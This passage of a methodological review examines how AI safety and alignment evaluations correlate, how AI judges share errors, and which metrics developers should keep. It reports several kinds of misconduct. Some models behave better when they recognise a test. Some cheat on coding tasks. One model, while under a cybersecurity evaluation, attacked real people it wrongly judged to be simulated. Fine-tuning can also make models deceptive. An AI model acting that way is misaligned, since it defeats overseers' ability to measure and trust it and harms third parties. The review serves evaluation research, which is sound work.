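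Content-safety suites can mislead by measuring one trait under several names. For example, scores for 18 harm categories may all reflect how strictly a model refuses. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) reports a possible case in long conversations. The safety sub-scores of the SafeDialBench benchmark rank models similarly, and several correlate above 0.93 with a test of handling sudden changes of topic. However, the study covered only nine models and compared many pairs of scores, which makes high correlations more likely to arise by chance.

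In the second case, benchmarks with the same label measure different traits. Readers may take a good result on one bias benchmark as evidence about bias in general, when another bias benchmark would have ranked the models differently. The suite then covers less than readers would expect from its headings, and adding up the scores under one heading hides the disagreement between benchmarks.

Auditors need to correlate metrics across labels to find those that measure the same property under different names, and within each label to find those that measure different properties under the same name. Counting labels reveals neither error, because the two can cancel out. The eight benchmarks in the IRT study carry four labels (harm refusal, over-refusal, contextual harm and truthfulness) and yield three factors. These counts are close even though the five harm-refusal benchmarks are spread over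 all three factors and over-refusal is one of those factors in reverse.

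## Whether alignment evaluations share one underlying trait

Refusal tests check whether a model turns down bad requests. Alignment evaluations test the model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives users, tells them what they want to hear (sycophancy), games the scoring of a task instead of doing it (reward hacking) or resists correction and shutdown. If all of these behaviours came from a single disposition, a developer could measure a few and infer the rest. Two studies from 2026 give very different estimates of how strongly these behaviours are correlated.

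### The two results

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. In many scenarios, a simulated user raises the pressure over several turns. In one, the user wants help polishing the pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and cites past fundraising success if the model objects. One model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded every conversation from 1 to 5.

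In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI collected scores on 33 existing public and internal evaluations that differ in topic, format and grading method.

| | Petrova and Burden | Jagadeesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | 37 behaviours | 33 evaluations |
| Models | 24 from nine developers | 13 from OpenAI, from o3 to GPT-5.5 |
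| Average correlation | 0.54 | 0.107 |
| Variance on the first component | 60.2% | 28.2% |
| The same, for unrelated scores | 14.4% (95th percentile) | 15.3–20.8% (95% range) |

Both results exceed chance, but the patterns differ. If every pair of metrics correlated at exactly the average, the first component would explain about 55 per cent of the variance in Petrova and Burden's data and 13 per cent in OpenAI's. Petrova and Burden's figure is only slightly higher than this, so their component mostly reflects agreement among nearly all the behaviours. OpenAI's figure is more than twice the 13 per cent, partly because small panels inflate it and partly because some groups of evaluations agree much more than others. For example, two sycophancy tests correlate strongly, but two reward-hacking tests, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, do not.

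OpenAI's shared component also predicts individual evaluations only weakly. When Jagadeesh and colleagues withheld each evaluation in turn and predicted its scores from the first component of the others, the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.288 on average. That is clearly above chance but far too low to justify replacing one evaluation with the rest.

Self-preservation was the only one of the 37 behaviours with a negative weight on Petrova and Burden's first component (−0.113). They interpret this to mean that generally well-aligned models show less self-preservation. But their scoring guide gives a 5 to a model that supports keeping a human-controlled kill switch, so a negative weight would mean that models with better scores elsewhere did slightly worse on self-preservation. Data from 24 models can't support either interpretation. The 95 per cent interval for a correlation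 of −0.113 runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so self-preservation may be unrelated to the other scores, or its scores may be too noisy to show a relationship.

### One developer's models against nine developers'

A panel with a narrow range of models produces weaker correlations, and OpenAI's panel covers only one developer. This leaves out most of the variation found in Petrova and Burden's results, where differences between developers account for about 76 per cent of the variance in overall scores, after a standard correction for the small number of models per developer. For example, all three Anthropic models score above 4.3 and all three Mistral models score below 3.2.

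Treating each score as a common part plus a part specific to the behaviour gives an estimate of the size of this effect. An average correlation of 0.54 means the common part has 1.17 times the variance of the specific part (0.54/0.46). If only the 24 per cent of common variance that lies within developers remained, that ratio would fall to 0.28 and the expected correlation to 0.22 (0.28/1.28). The choice of panel could therefore account for about three-quarters of the gap between 0.54 and 0.107.

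This estimate is rough because it assumes that the specific parts vary as much within a developer as between developers. If they vary less within a developer, the correlation would fall less. The estimate also averages over all nine developers, and OpenAI's 13 models may be more or less alike than other companies' models. Still, this explanation has more numerical support than the others.

Alignment scores, like capability scores, can rise together because some developers work on everything at once. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across objectives could produce the general factor they found without any single underlying trait.

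### One judge and one way of writing scenarios

Shared methods could have raised the 0.54 figure. Petrova and Burden's scenarios came from the researchers themselves and from two automated tools, Bloom and Petri, but they all have the same general format and the same judge graded them. In the content-safety benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. OpenAI's evaluations have less in common, which would reduce any agreement that comes from shared methods.

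A judge can create correlations between behaviours if it scores certain models higher on all of them because of their general style. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the same conversations 0.63 points higher on average than GPT-5.2 did, but leniency alone doesn't create correlations, because adding a constant to every model's score leaves them unchanged.

Petrova and Burden checked whether Claude, as a judge, favoured its own family by having GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro regrade about 450 conversations. The two models' scores correlated with Claude's at 0.77 and 0.72. Claude rated Claude models 0.34 points above the others, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini rated them 0.39 and 0.35 points above, so there was no sign that Claude favoured its own family. The check does not show whether all three judges reward the same style.

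Human ratings give mixed evidence. On 50 conversations, the judge's scores correlated with human raters' scores at 0.84, which suggests that it can tell good conduct from bad. But the judge and the raters seldom agreed on which faults a model had committed, with an F1 score of only 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that forms an overall impression of a response and then looks for reasons would show this pattern, and would also make separate behaviours look alike. Petrova and Burden point out that ambiguous lists of faults could produce the same disagreement.

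The scenarios may matter more than the judge. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, the partial shares of variance in a safety score were 0.52 for the model under test, 0.25 for the judge and 0.28 for the auditor, the model that plays the user. Judges disagreed largely about how severe a failure was, and such differences tend to cancel out when models are compared. Changing the auditor altered the comparison itself. That study used only eight scenarios, and Petrova and Burden's simulated users mostly follow scripts, so the figures don't transfer directly. They still suggest that using other judges to regrade conversations tests only part of the shared method.

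### How much is capability

Stronger models might do better on alignment tests because they understand the situation better. Petrova and Burden's general factor correlates at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across the 19 models that had both scores, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.39 to 0.88. They did not adjust the correlations between behaviours for capability, but their figures allow an estimate. If capability affects the behaviours only through the general factor, it accounts for 0.72² × 0.54, or 0.28, of the average correlation of 0.54. The partial correlation is then (0.54 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28), or 0.36. If the factor's correlation with capability were 0.88, the top of the interval, the partial correlation would still be about 0.2.

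Jagadeesh and colleagues adjusted for capability directly, using an average of scores in science, mathematics and software engineering. The average correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063, still above the chance range of −0.020 to 0.029. The first component's share hardly changed, at 28.8 per cent. Capability therefore explains part of the agreement in both studies, but it can't explain why one found so much more agreement than the other.

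The remaining 0.063 may not come from a common trait either. Many of OpenAI's 13 models are successive generations, and several kinds of training may have improved together from one release to the next. The chance range was calculated by randomly shuffling scores between models, which removes the effect of such a trend as well as that of a common trait, so comparing against that range can't distinguish the two.

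### A study that could decide

The two teams changed the panel and the tests at the same time. Swapping them would separate the explanations:

| If the main cause is | OpenAI's evaluations on the 24-model panel | Petrova and Burden's scenarios on OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| The range of models | High correlations | Low correlations |
| Shared scenarios and judging | Low correlations | High correlations |

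Outsiders could run much of this, because Petrova and Burden have released their scenarios and OpenAI's suite includes tests from 11 public sources. They could not run OpenAI's internal tests. A stricter version would test each behaviour with scenarios from two unrelated sources and grade each set with a different judge. If there is a general trait, deception and sycophancy scores should still correlate when the tests share neither source nor judge.

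Petrova and Burden also published the individual scores, so an analyst could test the panel explanation without new model runs by subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores and recalculating the correlations. An average correlation near 0.2 would support that explanation. If it stayed near 0.5, differences between developers could not be the main cause, and shared methods would become a more likely explanation.

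### Training one model as a test of shared causes

Correlations across models can't show whether improving one behaviour improves another. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this more directly with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. They trained two versions of a model with the same amount of computing, one of them on standard data only. For the other, they replaced 5 per cent of the data with realistic conversations in which they rewarded 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm.

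The second version scored higher on 44 of 53 other evaluations, with an average change of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The improvement depended on what the training rewarded, not just on the additional conversations. The beneficial-trait version improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations, while a version trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness improved significantly on none.

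The improvement also carried over to other subjects. A version whose training in beneficial conduct used only health conversations did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is stronger evidence for a shared cause than either set of correlations, because the two versions differed only in a known part of their training.

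However, the training rewarded many traits at once, so the gains could come from one general disposition or from several that each affect a few tests. The gains therefore aren't evidence for a single trait. Rewarding truthfulness alone and then measuring reward hacking would better test whether the two share a cause.

More frequent refusals and greater capability may also explain some of the gains. The trained version refused 23.9 per cent of prompts in the alignment suite, up from 13.2 per cent. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only the prompts that both versions answered, and found improvements on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven of those 20 evaluations measure traits the model was trained on. For the other 13, the average gain is 0.06, and for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal) it is only 0.002. The trained version was also more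 capable, gaining 4.7 points on GPQA and 7.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test.

The training result is compatible with an average correlation of 0.107. If every model in a panel has had similar training, that training can raise most of their scores without making the scores correlate, because correlations across the panel reflect only causes that vary between models.

### Similar totals with different failures

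The effects of harmful training can also spread across behaviours. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o only on insecure code led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers usually have a judge assess a model's answers to a small set of open questions, then report a single rate, the share of answers judged misaligned.

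Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, examined what that rate leaves out. They trained each of eight open-weight models separately on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, producing 104 altered models. They then measured eight behaviours on 3,202 items from established benchmarks. For each behaviour, a shift of 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result.

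The standard eight-question rate correlated strongly with the average shift (0.84) but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of altered models with identical rates, the median gap on the behaviour where the two models differed most was 0.28, four times what resampling the items would produce. In 63 per cent of the pairs whose largest gap exceeded 0.20, that gap was in deception. Training on insecure code gave an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but a discrimination shift of 0.18. Training on incorrect mathematics also gave a rate of 0.00, with a deception shift of 0.31.

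These differences exist even though the eight behaviours have an ED of only 1.63 and the first component explains 77.5 per cent of the variance. The second component, mainly deception, explains 9.8 per cent. A developer who kept only the overall rate would retain most of the statistical variation but miss a model that had become more deceptive.

The large first component does not strongly support a general alignment trait in ordinary models. Domingues and colleagues removed the differences between datasets before calculating it, so it mostly reflects how much more the training changed some of their eight original models than others. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, perhaps because the training method altered less of Qwen's unusual architecture. Anything that limits how much a model changes will limit all eight of its shifts together.

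### Judges that make the same mistakes

Scores on different alignment evaluations may agree because they reflect a general trait or because they share errors, for instance when several tests rely on AI judges that make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. This tendency was stronger for more accurate models and for models with the same developer or architecture.

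*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the effect in judges that choose the better of two responses. The errors of ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21. Ten such judges provide as much information as about 3.5 independent ones, by the formula for averaging correlated scores (10/(1 + 9 × 0.21)). Three frontier judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so they provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

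The same pattern appeared on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of responses for safety training:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight (five models, two prompts each) | 63% | 0.27 | 2.95 | 66.3% |
| Three frontier, from different companies | 71% | 0.60 | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight | 67% | 0.25 | 3.11 | 71.3% |

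Voting among the three frontier judges was no better than relying on one of them. The mixed group did best, because frontier and open-weight judges tended to make different mistakes. On RewardBench, a general benchmark, the three frontier judges were slightly better than the mixed group (93.3 against 91.5 per cent), so a group whose mistakes overlap less isn't always more accurate.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. If each judge erred independently on 5 per cent of pairs and 4 per cent of the labels were wrong, the judges would appear 91 per cent accurate and their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.4. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among their open-weight judges, but those judges err so often that a few wrong labels make little difference. For the frontier judges, 0.56 may overstate how strongly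 their real errors correlate.

Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of grader. The language-model judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include overly literal reading, unstated conventions in the grading guides and a tendency not to give top marks, but the data were insufficient to distinguish between them.

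These findings make Petrova and Burden's three-judge check less reassuring, because agreement among three frontier judges does not count as three independent confirmations. The researchers' comparison with human raters is better evidence, but it covers only 50 of the conversations.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, and this can affect every evaluation in a suite. Monitoring models in real use could show the difference, but that is becoming harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

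In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that examine the model's internal activity and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card offers little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

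Believing that a situation is artificial may improve a model's conduct in an honesty test but worsen it in a hacking test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

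### Errors that correlations cannot show

Suppose recognising a test adds 20 points to every model's honesty score. Three models that would score 50, 60 and 70 in real use then score 70, 80 and 90. Every score is 20 points too high, but correlations, ranks and ED stay the same because they don't depend on the level of the scores. They also stay the same if recognition cuts every model's failure rate by the same proportion, because correlations don't depend on scale either.

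In an extreme case, a model might misbehave in 20 per cent of real interactions but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 95 per cent of evaluation interactions, its measured failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. Thirty evaluations with this problem would all give reassuring results. If every other model in the panel behaved the same way, the correlations between evaluations could still be near zero, and a reader might mistake the results for thirty independent confirmations of safety.

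The outcome is different if the shift varies between models. Suppose two metrics are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and test recognition adds the same amount to both, with a variance of v across models. Their correlation becomes v/(1 + v), as it does for two metrics that share only general strength. A variance of 1.17 would give the 0.54 that Petrova and Burden found. A panel of older models that rarely recognise tests and newer ones that often do could therefore appear to have a general alignment trait. There is no evidence that this happened in their study, but the correlations couldn't rule it out.

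A judge's blind spot works the same way. If the judge overlooks a subtle form of manipulation equally in all models, every score is too high and the correlations are unaffected. If some models use that form more than others, the blind spot can alter the correlations too.

Finding these errors takes evidence from outside the suite. Judges can be checked against a sample of responses with trustworthy human labels, and test recognition can be checked by observing models in conditions they can't easily distinguish from real use. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' training experiment, 16 of the 53 evaluations used data from real conversations with users. The trained version improved on 14 of them, so its gains weren't confined to artificial tests. But the average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Test recognition could explain the difference,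 but so could the choice of behaviours or less room for improvement on the 16. Testing the same behaviours in both real and artificial conversations would help distinguish these explanations.

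## Deciding which metrics to keep, drop or add

Correlations can show that two metrics overlap, but whether a developer should drop one also depends on what the tests cost, how noisy they are, and how much harm a failure would do.

### Removing one metric at a time

Leave-one-out ED shows how much a metric contributes to a suite's effective dimensionality. The auditor removes the metric, recalculates ED and notes the change. Suppose the squares of all the entries in a correlation matrix of k metrics add up to S, and the squares of one metric's correlations with the others add up to q. Without that metric,

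ED = (k − 1)² / (S − 1 − 2q)

In the earlier example of nine metrics that correlate at 0.8 and an unrelated tenth, S is 56.08 and ED is 1.78. Removing the tenth lowers ED to 1.47. Removing one of the nine instead raises ED slightly, from 1.78 to 1.81, because the unrelated metric then makes up more of the suite.

Sha and Zhao found a similar contrast on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where removing MMLU-Pro changes the ED of the six scores by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, changes it by 0.30. IFEval has the weakest correlations with the other five, and they call it the only irreplaceable member of the suite. MMLU-Pro correlates at 0.96 with BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), so each looks expendable only while the other is present. An auditor should therefore recalculate ED after every removal.

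Leave-one-out ED can miss duplicates outside the largest group of metrics. Adding a near-copy of the unrelated metric to the suite of ten, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two, raises ED from 1.78 to 2.05. Removing the copy would then seem to reduce the suite's breadth, although the copy ranks the models almost exactly as the original does. Auditors therefore need the pairwise correlations too. Sha and Zhao suggest flagging pairs above 0.9 as redundant, and adding a new benchmark only if its highest positive correlation with the existing ones is below 0.7.

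### What 90 per cent coverage means

Greedy selection starts with no benchmarks, adds whichever one increases coverage most, and repeats until coverage reaches a target. Wang applied it to the stronger half of the models in the extended suite and found that seven of the 12 benchmarks gave 90 per cent coverage. Four of them (MuSR, GSM8K, IFEval and MMLU) were selected in more than 90 per cent of 500 resamples, while the other three varied. Wang recommends keeping those four permanently and rotating the rest.

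Coverage has a narrow meaning here. Each benchmark has a profile, which is the list of its correlations with every benchmark in the suite. Coverage is the share of the total variance in the standardized scores that lies in directions the chosen profiles can produce when added together with suitable weights. In a suite of two benchmarks that correlate at r, choosing one gives

coverage = (1 + 3r²) / (2(1 + r²))

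This is 50 per cent if the metrics are unrelated and 95 per cent if their correlation is 0.9. Seven of 12 unrelated benchmarks would cover 58 per cent, so Wang's 90 per cent reflects overlap among the benchmarks.

The 90 per cent figure measures variation in that suite's scores, not in models' abilities or the risks they pose. The suite contains no safety benchmarks except TruthfulQA, which some developers count as a safety test. A developer could cover all the variation in a suite's scores even if the suite had no test for cyberattacks.

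Wang also states that greedy selection always achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage for a set of the same size. This guarantee requires each benchmark to add less coverage as the set grows, which isn't always true. If two metrics correlate at 0.99 and ten others all measure exactly the small difference between them, either of the two covers 18 per cent of the suite alone, but together they cover all of it. For 12 benchmarks the guarantee hardly matters, since a computer can check all 792 sets of seven.

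### Keeping a ranking or keeping breadth

A set of benchmarks with high coverage doesn't necessarily preserve the ranking of models. Wang greedily selected seven benchmarks using the earliest quarter of the models, then used them to rank the latest quarter. This ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.876 with the full ranking, against an average of 0.887 for seven benchmarks chosen at random. (Kendall's correlation is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders.) Greedy selection did better than random choice with very small sets, scoring 0.71 against 0.53 with two benchmarks.

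Sha and Zhao tried every set of four benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The set that best reproduced the full ranking, with a correlation of 0.943, contained both BBH and MMLU-Pro. This is probably because the full average counts the trait they share twice, so a smaller set has to do the same to match it closely. Three benchmarks chosen for their independence gave a correlation of 0.837 and kept only five of the top ten models. A developer who wants to reproduce an existing ranking with fewer benchmarks may therefore keep duplicates that a developer who wants breadth would drop.

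The top of a composite ranking is especially fragile. Removing MMLU-Pro left about 97 per cent of model pairs in the same order, but the leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places. Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six scores:

| Weights | Draws in which the leader changed |
|---|---|
| Close to equal | 12% |
| Moderately unequal | 19% |
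| Every set of weights equally likely | 38% |
| Mostly on one or two benchmarks | 63% |

In the 38 per cent case, 23 different models reached first place. A leaderboard with thousands of models, many of them closely related, would have an unstable leader even if its benchmarks were well chosen. Still, the model that leads under equal weights ranks 441st in mathematics, so first place depends as much on the choice of weights as on any particular ability.

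Averages are least useful when two scores conflict. If two standardized scores correlate at r, their average correlates with each of them at

√((1 + r) / 2)

Sha and Zhao prove that no other positive weights would raise the lower of the two correlations. For MATH and MuSR in the curated panel, where r is −0.64, that lower correlation can be at most 0.42. For HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, whose correlation is between −0.67 and −0.77, the formula gives at most 0.41. A single score for refusal and over-refusal would therefore be a poor guide to either, and a developer should report the two separately.

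### Shortening tests instead of dropping them

A developer who needs to save money can often run fewer items from each benchmark and keep every subject. Item response theory (IRT) identifies the items that reveal most about a model. In the two-parameter version, an item's information is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where a is its discrimination and P is the model's chance of giving the safe response. Information is highest when P is 0.5. At that point, one item with a discrimination of 2 is worth 16 items with a discrimination of 0.5.

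Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this formula to build fixed and adaptive tests. The fixed tests have 25 items for each of their three factors, 75 in all, which is less than 2 per cent of the suite. On models not used to select the items, the refusal test had an error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for 25 random items, but the contextual harm test showed almost no improvement (0.065 compared with 0.067). In the adaptive tests, each item depends on the model's previous answers. About ten adaptive items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34 per cent less error than ten random items, at 1 to 3 per cent of the cost of the full benchmarks.

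IRT's advantage over random selection disappears fairly quickly as the number of items grows. With 50 items per benchmark, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks, so a developer who can run 50 items may not need IRT. Some benchmarks can also be shortened more than others. To keep a Kendall correlation of at least 0.95 with the full ranking, Sha and Zhao needed 8 per cent of the tasks in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard but 56 per cent of those in BigCodeBench.

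Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using short tests to monitor models throughout development. They caution that a short test covers no more than the full benchmark does, and that the same items may not remain informative for future models. Short tests are also poor at detecting rare failures. A model that fails on 1 per cent of requests will pass a test of ten typical requests about 90 per cent of the time.

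### Tests that every model passes

If every model in the panel gets the same score on a metric, the metric has no variance and its correlations are undefined, because the formula divides by zero, so the auditor has to leave it out of ED. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise removed items that every model passed or failed, along with unanswered ones, which reduced their suite from 5,255 to 5,067. That makes sense in a study of differences between models.

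A release decision depends on whether the model itself is dangerous. Suppose a model refuses all 300 requests in a test of help with nerve agents. With 95 per cent confidence, its failure rate on requests of that kind is below 1 per cent. If it had refused ten out of ten, the limit would be 26 per cent. These limits don't depend on how other models did, and a correlation with another test can't replace them. The developer should keep such a test, with enough requests to be useful, and require the model to pass it. If the harm is minor, the money is better spent on a harder version or a different test.

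### Indices whose parts need not agree

Dropping correlated metrics makes most sense when they all measure a single trait. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of measure. In a reflective measure, an underlying condition causes the indicators, as melancholia causes tiredness and low mood. The indicators should correlate, and removing one doesn't change what the measure means. In a formative measure, the indicators make up the concept, so removing one does change the meaning. For example, losing a job, getting divorced and losing a relative all add to life stress, but there is no reason to expect them to occur together.

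The Apgar score for newborns, which Desai and colleagues cite to defend bias benchmarks that disagree with each other, is an index of this kind. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for breathing, skin colour, heart rate, muscle tone and reflexes. According to *Enhanced Monitoring of the Preterm Infant during Stabilization in the Delivery Room*, these signs cover the respiratory, cardiovascular and nervous systems, and large studies have linked a total below 7 at five minutes to a higher risk of death and cerebral palsy.

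Virginia Apgar kept skin colour in her score even though doctors often disagreed about it. *The Apgar score and race* suggests she did so because colour changes later than breathing and heart rate. A baby with poor colour but good breathing and heart rate is recovering, while a baby with good colour but poor breathing has only just begun to struggle. Colour was therefore useful in combination with the other signs, and its reliability and correlations would not have shown this.

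Refusal strictness is closer to a reflective trait, so a developer can reasonably drop one of two refusal tests that agree. "Safe enough to release" is closer to a formative concept, because a model that helps build weapons is unsafe even if it never deceives anyone. Kruasom (2026) warns in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that deleting indicators for statistical reasons can conflict with the concept they are meant to represent. Developers also can't tell from statistics which kind of measure they have, since indicators may correlate only because they share a method.

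A developer could abuse this argument to defend any long list of tests. Fava, Sonino and Guidi (2025) suggest a useful limit in *Measuring clinical findings*, where they say each part of a medical index should add information of its own. They also point out that two highly correlated scales may differ in how well they detect change, because of the items they don't share. In a safety suite, a test might add information about a particular danger even if it adds none about how models rank.

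Even well-chosen metrics can produce a misleading overall score. For example, nine scores of 99 and one of 40 average 93.1, which hides the low score. Avila and colleagues call this cancellation. For grave risks, requiring a minimum score on each test avoids the problem.

### When training breaks a correlation

Two metrics may correlate only because developers have so far improved both together. Sha and Zhao acknowledge that highly correlated items may test distinct abilities that happen to vary together in current models. If a developer drops one metric and trains models to score well on the other, the correlation may no longer hold.

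Suppose metrics A and B have a correlation of 0.9 across past models. After standardization, the best prediction of a model's B score is 0.9 times its A score, with a typical error of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. The developer now trains a model on items like those in A, and its A score rises to 2 standard deviations above average, so its predicted B score is 1.8. If the training taught the model only to handle A's format, its B score might stay at 0. That is 1.8 below the prediction, or about four times the typical error. The developer would see this gap only by continuing to run B.

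Correlated capabilities can also move in opposite directions. Mathematics and instruction-following scores correlate positively across the full Open LLM Leaderboard, but Sha and Zhao cite work by Fu and colleagues in which training on long chains of reasoning improved formal reasoning and made models worse at following instructions. Other work they cite found that models trained for stronger reasoning produced more harmful output. It is unclear how often correlations between safety metrics break in this way.

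A duplicate metric is most useful when the developer keeps it out of training. If the metric used in training rises and the duplicate doesn't, the model has probably learned the test rather than the behaviour. A short version of the duplicate may be enough for routine checks.

### Noise that looks like a new dimension

Selecting metrics for low correlations has the opposite danger of favoring noisy metrics, because noise also raises ED. Leave-one-out ED would rank the unrelated tenth metric in the example above as the most valuable in the suite even if it were a column of random numbers.

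A duplicate metric can also look new if it is noisy enough. Two tests of exactly the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.65, will correlate at only about 0.65, which is below Sha and Zhao's cutoff of 0.7 for adding a benchmark.

One of their own results shows how strong this effect can be. They used greedy selection to find the 50 BigCodeBench tasks with the highest ED, and reached 37.8, compared with 28.9 for all 1,140 tasks. But with 153 models, 50 completely unrelated tasks would have an ED of about 37.7, so the high ED is not evidence that the selected tasks measure 38 separate skills. The selected tasks were not pure noise, because together they ranked the models much as the full benchmark did (a Kendall correlation of 0.85).

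A developer should therefore repeat a seemingly independent test before adding it, and check that any ranking that recurs reflects the intended behaviour.

### Finding risks that nobody has tested

To find risks that its evaluation suite doesn't test, a developer needs a list of risks from outside the suite, and can then mark which tests address each one. Analyzing the suite's scores can't reveal these gaps, because the scores come only from tests already in the suite.

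*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) mapped the questions in six public benchmarks to the capabilities and behavioural tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice. A language model classified the 194,955 questions, after the researchers had checked its classifications against human labels. On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions were about hallucination and 31.2 per cent were about unreliable performance. No question addressed evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

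Because of these gaps, a developer couldn't complete this part of a risk assessment with the six benchmarks alone. The benchmarks are mostly general tests, with MMLU and BBQ supplying nearly 90 per cent of the questions, so we can't infer from the gaps what developers test privately.

The tests for a risk can also all be narrow in the same way. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* maps 40 benchmarks to a list of risks and records how each benchmark works. Six focus on an agent's memory and stored state, but all six run in a sandbox and apply pressure only through the agent's environment. None of the 40 benchmarks checks whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarizes a long conversation to save space. A developer's map should therefore record the test method as well as the risk.

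Lists of risks also have gaps. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined 210 benchmarks and found that most test predefined risks with predetermined triggers. Less scripted tests have occasionally exposed unexpected problems, such as herding among agents. The paper recommends that benchmark designers document which risks they leave out.

Another approach is to compare the text of the test items. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, applied it to five open safety benchmarks:

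1. A language model converted each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar numbers.
2. An algorithm reduced these lists to points on a two-dimensional map.
3. A clustering method divided the points into six groups.
4. GPT-4 labelled the groups after reading a few prompts from each.

The groups included hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning, and the benchmarks covered them unevenly. GretelAI's prompts concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. A developer that used only one of these benchmarks could look at the others to find subjects that its own benchmark covers poorly.

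The map is approximate. One method of choosing the number of groups gave five groups and another gave six. Bennion and colleagues used a confidence level of 85 per cent instead of the usual 95. They also warn that the results depend on the model that converts the text and on Western ideas of harm in the benchmarks. Prompt length may also have affected the groups, since the median prompt had over 700 characters in two benchmarks but at most 136 in the other three.

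Clustering can't find a risk that all five benchmarks omit. It also compares the subjects of prompts, not models' results on them, so prompts about weapons and fraud may be far apart on the map even if the same models refuse both. The developer therefore needs the score matrix to find overlapping results, as well as the map to find missing subjects.

### A decision table

In this table, a metric has high correlation if it correlates above about 0.9 with at least one other metric, and high reliability if its reliability is about 0.8 or more. Low reliability normally prevents a high correlation, so finding the two together suggests that the metrics share noise.

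| Correlation | Reliability | Harm if a model fails | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Limited | Drop one of the pair, or keep a short version outside training |
| High | High | Grave | Keep both, but don't count them as independent evidence |
| High | Low | Any | Recalculate from separate runs before deciding |
| Low | High | Limited | Keep if the behaviour matters to users |
| Low | High | Grave | Keep, and add a second test that uses a different method |
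| Low | Low | Limited | Drop, or don't add |
| Low | Low | Grave | Keep, and add items or runs until the result is reliable |
| Undefined, every model passes | Undefined | Limited | Replace with a harder test, or drop |
| Undefined, every model passes | Undefined | Grave | Keep as a required check, and look for a harder version |
| No test exists | – | Grave | Build one, and report the gap until it is ready |

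## What current system cards reveal about their own breadth

A developer can rerun a test, change the judge or add rival models before it decides how much to trust a metric. Outsiders have only the system card and a few companion documents. These usually describe what the developer tested, and often how, but they seldom give enough information to tell whether two results are independent.

### Counting the evaluations in one card

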